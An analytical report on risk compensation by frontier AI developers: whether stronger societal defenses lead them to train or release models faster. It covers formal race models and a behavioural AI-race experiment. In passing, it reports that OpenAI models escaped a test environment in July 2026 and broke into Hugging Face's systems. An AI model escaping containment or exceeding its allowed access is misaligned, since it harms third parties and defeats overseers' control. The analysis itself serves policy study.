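# Do Frontier AI Developers Change Their Pace in Response to Society's Defenses?

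## What risk compensation requires of an AI developer

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because people believe that they or others are better protected. The idea comes mostly from road safety, where researchers have argued for decades about whether people in safer cars drive faster. James Hedlund summarized the hypothesis in a 2000 lecture on injury prevention: people "use up" the extra safety through riskier actions. A similar worry has arisen about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They might feel free to move faster if society gets better at withstanding harm from AI.

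Suppose a country spends heavily on tools that find and patch flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies, and after two years those systems are much harder to break into. An AI company has a new model that is very good at finding such flaws, and had planned to hold it back. Its leaders look at the patched systems, conclude that the model would now do less damage, and release it six months earlier than planned. Criminals then get a stronger tool sooner, which undoes some of the safety the country paid for, and could undo all of it if the model is dangerous enough.

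Countries have their own reasons to invest in such defenses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, argues that a nation able to absorb AI accidents and attacks keeps more of AI's benefits and could overtake a rival that built advanced AI first. So defenses will probably grow whatever developers do in response, and what developers do matters a good deal.

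### The chain from a defense to a faster release

For the company in the example to speed up because of the country's spending, five things have to be true.

1. The defense exists when the company decides. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, compares a game in which an AI lab moves first and outsiders add safety work afterwards with a game in which the outsiders move first. Compensation is possible only when the outsiders move first, because only then can the lab adjust to what they did. Money that a parliament has voted and no hospital has spent should change nothing, unless the company's leaders count on it in advance.

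2. The people who set the pace notice the defense. Better brakes invite drivers to go faster and shatterproof windscreens do not, according to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, because drivers can perceive the brakes. A lot of software patching is more like the windscreen. Developers do have formal ways of noticing: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy from May 2026, lists external research and data among the inputs to its risk assessments. But it isn't enough for an analyst to notice. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". News of a defense, like news of a risk, still has to reach whoever signs off on a launch.

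3. The defense lowers the harm those people expect. Their belief does the work here, whatever the truth about the defense. A well-advertised patching campaign that fixed very little could still embolden a company, and an excellent one that its leaders distrusted would not. Trammell finds that misperception can enlarge the compensation, shrink it or leave it alone. OpenAI's framework has a natural place for outside defenses to enter the calculation, since the company estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

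4. Caution was binding, meaning that concern about harm was holding the company below the pace it would otherwise choose. A commenter on Trammell's post called this "meaningful restraint" and doubted in 2024 that any existed. Trammell mostly agreed, and expected that this could change. The concern also has to be about the right harm. If the company is holding the model back because it might help someone make a pathogen, patched hospital software gives it no reason to hurry.

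5. No stronger force fixes the pace. Say the company's caution would allow a launch on July 1, but its data centers can't serve the model before September 1. A defense that moves the cautious date forward to May 1 leaves the launch on September 1. A rival can have the same effect from the other side: if the board has resolved to match a competitor's launch in June no matter what, the state of the hospitals is irrelevant. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, makes the equivalent point about road users, for whom a motive to adapt is necessary but not sufficient. They must also be able to change what they do.

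Break any one of these and the release date stays where it was, and the country keeps all the safety it bought. This makes the worry more demanding than it sounds. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the five were independent, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. (The numbers are only an illustration, and in practice a link can hold weakly, in which case the company speeds up a little.)

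### Whose protection is it?

Societal defenses are protections outside the developer that limit the harm AI can do, such as patched software, screening of DNA orders, vaccines, and controls on advanced chips. Developer safeguards are protections a company builds around its own model, such as classifiers that block misuse, monitoring, and secure training environments.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a closely related distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They trace harm from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. "Capability-modifying" measures act on development and spread. "Adaptation" acts later, by making harmful use harder (avoidance), stopping the use from doing damage (defence), or limiting the consequences (remedy). For example, a developer can train its model to refuse to write phishing emails,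 which trick people into handing over passwords. Others can punish the fraudsters, improve spam filters, and compensate the victims.

Chip controls are hard to place in this scheme. They affect which models get built, so Bernardi and colleagues would presumably classify them as capability modification. But risk compensation depends on who supplies the protection. A developer that relaxed because export controls had held back a foreign competitor would be relying on somebody else's defense, just as it would with a vaccine.

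Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how they spread. Risk compensation occurs when those things change in response to better defenses. The definition is meant to classify measures, not to predict that developers will ignore them. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a way to make open release of models less dangerous, so that society can rely less on restricting it. On that view, allowing somewhat faster or wider release is part of the defenses' purpose. It becomes a problem when the added risk cancels most of the gain.

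A test of whether developers respond to society's defenses must separate those defenses from the developers' own safeguards. A company that releases a model after improving its misuse classifiers is responding to its own safeguards. If that counted, many ordinary launches would look like proof that developers respond to society's defenses. Trammell's own example, that training with human feedback may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models, has this problem. That may well be risk compensation, but the protection is inside the model, so the example gives a government very little help in deciding whether to pay for patching. Astra, an OpenAI model, is a similar case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy, and as a result OpenAI had to strengthen its own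 safeguards.

Restricted access, where a developer gives a model to vetted security teams before the public, is hard to classify as either a developer's safeguard or one of society's defenses, because the developer controls it but often uses it to improve defenses elsewhere. It makes sense to classify a later, wider release by the reason for it. The release was a response to society's defenses if the company opened access because software vendors had fixed the flaws, and to the company's own safeguards if it did so because its classifiers had improved.

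### Training, internal use and release

A developer's pace has three parts: how fast it trains more capable models, how fast it puts them to work internally, and how fast it releases them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life in the same way. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that a model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

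Management and the research teams make most of the decisions about training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Safety, security and research staff can also stop an individual job, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

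A developer can slow internal use of a model separately from its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The board committee has the clearest power over releases. It can halt one altogether, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The group also notes that OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models in internal use, while the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models deployed externally.

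Society's defenses should matter most for release, because that is when people outside the company get access to the model. During training, the danger depends mainly on the company's own containment, though outside defenses can matter before release too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so Hugging Face's security affected how much harm an unreleased model could do. Release dates are still the natural place to look first for a response to society's defenses. But they are easy to misread, because a company can delay a model's release to help defenders while training its successor at full speed.

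### Four ways to respond

Whether a company cares about defenses, and which way the concern pushes it, are separate matters. There are four basic patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Effect of better defenses on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Faster because defenses are strong | The company releases early because hospitals have patched their software | Speeds it up |
| Slower because defenses are weak | The company waits for hospitals to patch | Speeds it up |
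| Faster because defenses are weak | The company releases early so that hospitals can use the model to find flaws | Slows it down, or removes a reason to hurry |
| No response | The company launches when its data centers are ready | None |

Waiting for hospitals to patch is careful, but it also counts as evidence for the worry, because the release date then moves earlier or later with the defenders' progress. Suppose a model is ready in March, and the company promises to release it once the main software vendors have fixed the flaws the model found. Without extra funding, the vendors finish in October. If the government doubles their funding and they finish in July, the company releases the model three months earlier.

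The delay may still be a good idea. Systems will have been patched by July, so a release then could easily do less harm than one in March would have. Sensitivity to society's defenses is only a precondition for the harmful kind of risk compensation. That sensitivity also depends on how the company words its promise. If the company promises defenders a head start of exactly 90 days, it has considered their needs in choosing the number, but faster patching won't bring the release forward.

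If a developer treats weak defenses as a reason to hurry, investing in defense would remove some of the urgency, which is the reverse of the original worry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favor those who protect systems, and urges that defenders get the means to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. This could be an argument for keeping a strong model from the public until the weaknesses are fixed, or equally for rushing the model to defenders before the window closes. A company might do both, giving security teams early access and releasing the model to the public later. A general statement of concern about defenders therefore does not show whether a developer will speed up or slow down.

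### What would count as evidence

Good evidence that a developer responded to society's defenses combines a dated statement, in which someone with power over the pace names a defense outside the company, with a change of pace that fits the statement in timing, direction and subject. Both are needed because a statement is easy to make without acting on it, and a change of pace alone has too many possible explanations. For example, a release that follows a national patching campaign may also follow a rival's launch or the opening of a data center. The date matters because it is easy to come up with a reason for a decision after the fact.

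OpenAI's statement of August 18, 2026 is a good example of this kind of evidence. It has a date, it comes from the company that made the decision, and it describes specific changes to training. OpenAI attributes the changes to the Hugging Face incident, early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, and rapid progress in internal research, which together called for better monitoring, alignment (work on making models behave as intended) and containment. The statement is strong evidence that caution can now constrain training, at least for weeks at a time, and that the pace of training depends on how far the company trusts its own safeguards. But it does not cite the readiness of anyone outside OpenAI, so it is not evidence of a response to society's defenses.

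Trammell notes that labs would react to safety work only after a lag, so if they haven't sped up a month later, that is weak evidence that they won't.

Private motives are even harder to establish. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation, which is observable behavior, from risk homeostasis, a supposed mental drive to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. Observing the behavior does not establish the drive. Outsiders often can't even see a company's behavior properly. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, but as Not For Private Gain points out, when and why are not public. The reason for either request could have been the state of the world's cyber defenses or a missing test result.

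The reasons that companies do publish are probably skewed as well. A company looks good when it announces that it waited so that defenders could prepare, but its lawyers would likely strike out a statement that it went faster because it expected others to contain the damage. The public record should therefore contain more delays for the sake of defenders than accelerations because of them, even if both were equally common. The delays are still worth taking seriously as evidence, because a company that ties a delay to the readiness of defenders has revealed what would make it speed up, whether or not it ever says so.

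## Formal models of how a developer trades speed against risk

If a developer's caution responds to society's defenses, the strength of that response matters. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of how a developer trades speed against risk. These models help identify which facts about a company would matter, but they can't show how a particular company behaves.

### One developer with no rivals

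Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* contains the simplest model. It has a single AI lab that chooses a level of capability, C, which stands for how powerful its system is, how widely the lab deploys it, or both. Before the lab chooses, people outside it have already done some amount of safety work, S. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe.

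The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), where exp is the exponential function. It starts at 100 percent when C is zero and falls as the lab pushes C up, but it falls more slowly when S is large. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k. Here k is the value of life without AI relative to a catastrophe, which counts as zero. A positive k means that the people at the lab would rather have no advanced AI than a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case. The lab maximizes its expected payoff:

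exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The lab does best to keep raising C while the gain exceeds the loss, which is until C + k = S. The best choice is therefore C = S − k when S exceeds k, which gives a survival probability of exp(−(1 − k/S)), and C = 0 otherwise.

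As S grows, k/S shrinks, and so does the chance of survival. With k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. If outsiders double their safety work to S = 4, the lab moves to C = 3 and the chance of survival drops to 0.47. Had the lab stayed at C = 1, the extra safety work would have raised it to 0.78.

Trammell points out that if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash. Flying became worthwhile because it became safer. Similarly, safety work in this model reduces how much safety the lab gives up for each unit of capability (C), so the lab chooses more capability.

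How much more depends on k. If k = 0, the lab regards life without AI as no better than catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work others do. A lab with a positive k has something to lose, so it is very careful when S is small. As S grows and large values of C become attractive, the fixed k matters less to its choice, and survival falls toward 0.37. Extra safety work raises survival only if k is negative.

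When S doubles, the lab rationally accepts more danger in exchange for more benefit, and its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Whether anyone else should object depends on how much of that benefit reaches them. If the public also has k = 1 but gets only half as much benefit from each unit of capability, its expected payoff still rises, from 0.91 to 1.18. If it gets only a tenth as much, the public's expected payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

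Trammell meant S to represent work that makes AI systems themselves safer, so reading it as society's defenses is an interpretation. The algebra still holds if outside defenses change the odds in the same way, for example if a vaccine stockpile makes a given AI model less likely to lead to catastrophe. But a lab has to know about a safety technique to use it, as Trammell notes, whereas it may not notice that a hospital has patched its software. Many of the harms that defenses limit also fall well short of extinction and mostly affect people outside the lab, and Trammell's model doesn't account for such harms.

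The model also leaves out the lab's own safety work. A real developer might respond to better defenses by spending less on its own safeguards without changing its release plans. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, though either would leave the public worse off.

The shape of the survival curve also matters a lot. Under the formula exp(−C/S), safety work stretches the whole curve, so doubling S lets the lab double C at the same risk. Trammell shows that other curves with a similar property give similar results. For example, if survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, survival stays at two-thirds whatever S is.

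A defense that covers only the system the lab already plans to release can improve safety without leading the lab to release a stronger one. Suppose S is 2 and the lab plans C = 1 as before. A new defense makes every system up to C = 1 harmless but does nothing about stronger ones. Releasing at C = 1 is now worth 2 to the lab, while anything stronger is worth at most 1.21. The lab therefore stays at C = 1, and the probability of survival rises from 0.61 to 1. Trammell recommends looking for roughly this kind of work, which makes a medium-capability system safer without doing the same for a more capable one held back out of fear. Patches for the flaws that current models can find might qualify. Rewriting the software so that it has far fewer flaws would protect people better, but it would also make the next model look safer to release.

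### A developer that is already going as fast as it can

So far the lab could raise C without limit, but real labs run out of chips, data and customers. Suppose C can't go above 3, and keep k = 1.

| Safety work, S | C with no cap | Survival | C with a cap of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
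| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Up to S = 4 the cap makes no difference. At S = 8 the lab would choose C = 7, but the cap limits it to 3, so the additional safety work makes everyone safer. Survival falls at first and then recovers, but safety work must triple, from 2 to 6, before survival returns to 0.61.

A lab at its cap isn't limited by caution. At S = 8, it would choose C = 3 even if half of the safety work disappeared. Trammell thinks a response of exactly zero is slightly unrealistic, since making planes 1 percent safer would probably make pilots very slightly more careless. Close to the cap, extra capability is worth almost nothing, so even a tiny risk would keep the lab just below it, and better defenses would let the lab move slightly closer.

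Distance from the cap helps explain why risk compensation seems strong in some activities and weak in others. In NASCAR racing, driving a bit faster noticeably improves the chance of winning, so drivers have a reason to use every improvement in safety to go faster. Airline pilots have little reason to do the same, because flying recklessly would save their passengers only a few minutes.

The commenter on Trammell's post who saw no "meaningful restraint" in 2024 was in effect comparing AI companies to the pilot. The commenter thought that restraint might never come, with the world going at nearly full speed until it got "death or glory". Safety work would then be good in the straightforward way. Trammell expected a change because the systems of 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and later ones might be both. If a future system offered utopia when it worked and carried a large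 risk of disaster, a cautious lab would stop far below what it could do, and a safety improvement could then move it a long way. (OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 suggests that the change may have begun.)

The commenter added that much safety research would help even in that future, because it helps companies agree more closely on how large the risks are. This makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company presses ahead alone. Most societal defenses don't have this benefit. When a hospital patches its software, for example, AI companies learn very little about how dangerous their models are.

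Governments can also create a cap. Trammell suggests policies that limit C as one way to increase safety without prompting developers to compensate. Controls on advanced chips may work partly this way, because they make capability scarcer or more expensive without making a given model safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that higher prices for computing power probably improve safety if safety research needs a growing share of that power as capabilities increase.

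### Misjudged defenses and slow reactions

Trammell also considers a lab that always believes there is twice as much safety work, S, as there really is. With k = 1, the lab chooses C = 3 when S is 2, and the actual probability of survival is 0.22. When S is 4, it chooses C = 7, and the probability is 0.17. Doubling S lowers survival by a little over a fifth, the same proportion as before, so a steady bias of this kind makes the situation more dangerous without changing how strongly survival responds to new safety work.

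Survival also depends on whether the developer correctly judges how much the new work has changed S. If S doubles from 2 to 4 and the developer never notices, it stays at C = 1 and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If the developer wrongly believes that S has doubled, it moves to C = 3 and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. A well-advertised but useless patching campaign is therefore much worse than no campaign if the developer was holding back.

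Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023) that work on alignment could create a similar "false sense of security". They recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to change or withdraw a deployment if evidence of serious problems emerges. A commenter on Trammell's post suggested telling people plainly when a safety measure has achieved less than they think, and Trammell agreed. That advice seems even more useful for society's defenses, because governments and security firms have reasons to exaggerate how well protected they are.

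Delays make compensation less harmful. After S reaches 4 but before the lab moves to C = 3, survival is 0.78, and the defense provides its full intended benefit. Trammell therefore prefers safety work in areas where developers will be slow to adjust. He thinks the delay can be long with cars, because drivers need time to learn that their cars have become safer, for instance by seeing fewer friends and relatives injured. AI companies could presumably adjust faster than drivers, because they release new models often and employ people to study risk.

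### What rivals add

Real developers have competitors, and a company that waits may lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, because its score is its capability minus s and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

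In the easiest version to solve, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, only that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some number μ. Each team's level of precautions is s, from 0 to 1, and the enmity between teams is e. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full precautions if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and two bitter rivals (e = 1), each takes half of the possible precautions and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five bitter rivals, disaster follows 80 percent of the time. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions.

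Armstrong and colleagues' model has no term for outside defenses, but one is simple to add. Suppose defenses stop a fraction d of the disasters that the winner would otherwise cause. Skipping a precaution is then less dangerous, and winning is worth more because it is less likely to end in disaster. Both changes push the teams to take fewer precautions. The same balancing of gain against loss gives an overall chance of a safe outcome of (1 − d)μ/(en), as long as the teams take some precautions but not full ones.

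For the two bitter rivals, the chance of a safe outcome is 50 percent without defenses. It falls to 40 percent when defenses stop a fifth of disasters and to 33 percent when they stop a third. By then the teams have no precautions left to drop, so better defenses start to help. The chance returns to 50 percent when defenses stop half of all disasters and reaches 80 percent when they stop four-fifths. The pattern is the same for Trammell's lab with a cap.

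The result changes if cutting corners gains a team very little. When μ is 4, differences in capability matter much more than differences in precautions, and both rivals take full precautions as long as defenses stop less than half of all disasters.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about military technology, models two states that can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker but safer version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. Their choices change abruptly at certain levels of risk. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys the weaker version, and both states use their most powerful versions if the laggard catches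 up. Below 17 percent, both use their most powerful versions from the start. Making the technology safer, say from 21 percent to 16 percent, can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Below 17 percent, every further improvement helps because the states are already using their most powerful versions.

These thresholds move up when enmity is higher, because states are willing to take the worst risks even when the technology is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk between bitter enemies than between milder rivals. It is still much better to have milder rivals, but they show more restraint and so have more of it to lose when the technology becomes safer.

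The jump is even sharper in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which models developers who copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff. Suppose that careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and that the prize for winning is large. Careful development spreads if carelessness leads to disaster more than about 78 percent of the time. Below that, carelessness spreads, even though developers as a group would do better by being careful as long as the risk is above 33 percent. A defense that lowered the risk from 80 to 75 percent could therefore make the whole field careless. Lowering it further, to 40 percent, would prevent disasters without changing anyone's behavior. Real people may not switch so abruptly, which an experiment with human players can test.

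Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the rule that the highest score always wins. They add a term, decisiveness, for how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. If winning is mostly luck, states gain little from reducing precautions and take nearly full ones. If a small lead decides the race, precautions usually fall. They argue that early atomic research fits this pattern because scientists in several countries openly published key results on fission while success was very uncertain, and the United States became more secretive and took more risks once a bomb looked achievable. A race between AI companies would presumably become more sensitive to outside defenses as the path to winning became clearer.

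Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the expected safety of a race rises or stays the same as the average harm from a disaster increases. They use this result to compare democracies with autocracies, assuming that democracies mind disasters more. It also implies that if defenses such as better hospitals and faster recovery make a disaster less harmful, the racers will take fewer precautions or the same number. The proof doesn't show how large any drop would be, and people could easily be better off with somewhat more frequent disasters that each do much less harm.

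If better defenses lead AI developers to take more risk, the extra risk seems more likely to offset part of the benefit than to cancel or exceed it, because those more dramatic results depend on strong assumptions about the shape of the curves. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive model, designed by Trager, Stafford and three colleagues, of the tradeoff between safety and performance. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But the breakthrough can increase total risk only if it helps equally at every level of performance and the race follows one particular rule for choosing the winner, which Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice. Trammell is more worried about backfiring when a lab is far below its cap, but also expects compensation to be partial in most cases.

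Modeling Cooperation also points out that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because those companies are already going as fast as they can and can't speed up in response. The same applies to society's defenses. When a country patches its hospitals' software, it gets the full benefit if the developer never worried about harm to hospitals, since the patches don't change that developer's pace.

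### When other people pay for the damage

In most of these models, a disaster is as bad for whoever causes it as for everyone else. That assumption is reasonable for extinction but much less so for an attack on a hospital. Guest and colleagues describe what can go wrong as a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough that its developer has a reason to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. They are writing about alignment work, which can push a system into the valley by making it somewhat safer, but a better outside defense could do the same.

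Suppose a company can earn $200 million by releasing a model, but the model might enable a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. The release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the chance of an attack is below 2 percent. But the company expects to bear only a fifth of the damage, or $2 billion, through lawsuits, lost customers and its leaders' own regret, so it will release the model at any risk below 10 percent. In the valley between 2 and 10 percent, the company releases the model even though the expected damage to society exceeds the gain.

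Now a national patching program cuts the chance of an attack from 12 percent to 5 percent, so the company releases the model it had been holding back. On average, the company makes $100 million after paying its share of the damage, while society as a whole, including the company, loses $300 million.

If the company bears only 2 percent of the damage, the same program clearly succeeds. An attack would cost the company at most $200 million, the same as its revenue, so it releases the model whatever the risk. Patching reduces the expected damage to society from $1.2 billion to $500 million. The company's own expected cost falls from $24 million to $10 million, which is too small a change relative to its revenue to affect its behavior.

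| Share of damage the company bears | Highest risk at which it releases | What it does when patching cuts the risk from 12% to 5% | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | Holds the model back before and after | None |
| 20% | 10% | Releases a model that it had held back | Loses $300 million |
| 2% | Any risk | Releases the model before and after | Gains $700 million |

The company that bears all of the damage would wait to release the model until patching had cut the risk below 2 percent, at which point the release would be good for everyone. Compensation causes harm in the middle row, where the company cares enough to delay the release, but not for as long as it should.

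Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, which arises when someone other than the decision-maker bears the harm from a decision. The patching program lowers the chance of harm, so the company's response to it is risk compensation. Moral hazard makes that response bad for society. Guest and colleagues would address the valley directly with a licensing system that lets a regulator block deployments carrying more risk than society is willing to accept. In the example, a regulator that enforced the 2 percent limit would keep the model off the market until the patching was good enough.

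The share of the harm that a company bears probably varies with the type of harm. Its leaders would die in a human extinction, so they have strong personal reasons to care about defenses against one. A ransomware attack on a rural hospital would barely affect them unless a court made them pay for the damage. On this reasoning, ordinary cyber defenses should affect a developer's pace less than defenses against the worst outcomes. A liability law could change that. If it made the company in the bottom row pay a fifth of the damage, the company would not go ahead with the release at a 12 percent risk, and it would then have a reason to follow the progress of patching.

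## Behavioral evidence from a simulated AI race and from driving

Formal models of AI races predict that competitors will often take more risk once risk-taking becomes less dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simple version of this prediction in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where people played an AI race for money at three levels of danger. The record on driving is much longer, because economists have argued since the 1970s about how drivers respond to safer cars.

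### A race with a £2 prize

Each volunteer represented a company racing another volunteer's company for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more within the round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and when the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

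Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent and kept the other rules the same. Lowering the maximum is roughly like improving a defense, because it makes the same conduct less dangerous. If people compensate, they should play Unsafe more often when the maximum is low.

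The table gives average earnings, in units, for players who never change their minds.

| Player | Opponent | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a Safe opponent, the maximum risk should matter a lot, because playing Unsafe nearly doubles a player's earnings at 10 percent but is a very bad choice at 90 percent. Against an Unsafe opponent, always playing Unsafe beats always playing Safe in all three conditions, though only barely at 90 percent. (At 90 percent, a player would do better still by deliberately falling half a step behind and then playing Unsafe, because the loser keeps about 17 units and faces no setback.) So a player who expects the opponent to play Unsafe has much less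 reason to care about the maximum risk.

### How the players responded to the risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict who played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points, but there was no sign of a large response.

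Players in the 10 percent condition chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, more often than in the other two conditions. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players' averages (p = 0.027 against the 60 percent condition and p = 0.016 against the 90 percent condition). One figure caption in the paper has the direction backwards, but the averages and the regressions both show that Unsafe play was most common at 10 percent.

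There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Fernández Domingos and Han added the condition after seeing how people behaved in the first two. The simple comparison also treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. In a regression that accounts for the pairing and adjusts for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk, the difference is not significant. The coefficients for the 60 and 90 percent conditions are −0.183 and −0.245, with standard errors of 0.210 and 0.183. The conditions also ran on different dates and attracted different people. In the 10 percent condition, 69 percent of the players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition.

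Even if the gap is real, the increase in Unsafe play offset only about 3 percent of the reduction in risk, on a rough calculation. A winner who plays Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time has about a 33 percent chance of a setback when the maximum is 60 percent. Cutting the maximum to 10 percent would lower that chance to 5.6 percent if nobody changed their behavior, and to 6.4 percent if Unsafe play rose to 64 percent.

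### How they responded to each other

The clearest pattern in the experiment was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. In its simpler form, the coefficient on the opponent's last move is 0.863, so the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 percent. In the fullest version, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player whose own last move was Safe.

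This may overstate how much players provoked one another. A different model, of the type Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, lets each pair have its own general level of aggression. In that model, the coefficient drops to 0.282 and is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction probably comes from pairs who were aggressive throughout, perhaps because of how the first round went. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it somewhat more often later.

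The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant. The relationship also depended on the player's own last move (interaction 0.466, p = 0.011). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position mattered, but the experiment doesn't support a simple rule that players take more risks the further behind they are.

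Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies, two of which begin with a fixed move and then imitate the opponent. When earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, the model predicts that Unsafe play will nearly vanish at high risk, but real players still chose it more than half the time. The model fits their choices best when earnings have very little influence and random variation is high, so it only weakly supports any particular account of what they were thinking.

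None of the findings about opponents and race position came from the registered hypotheses. Each choice also depended on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients describe associations and may not show what one move caused. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without one, and the recommendation that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure goes somewhat beyond the data.

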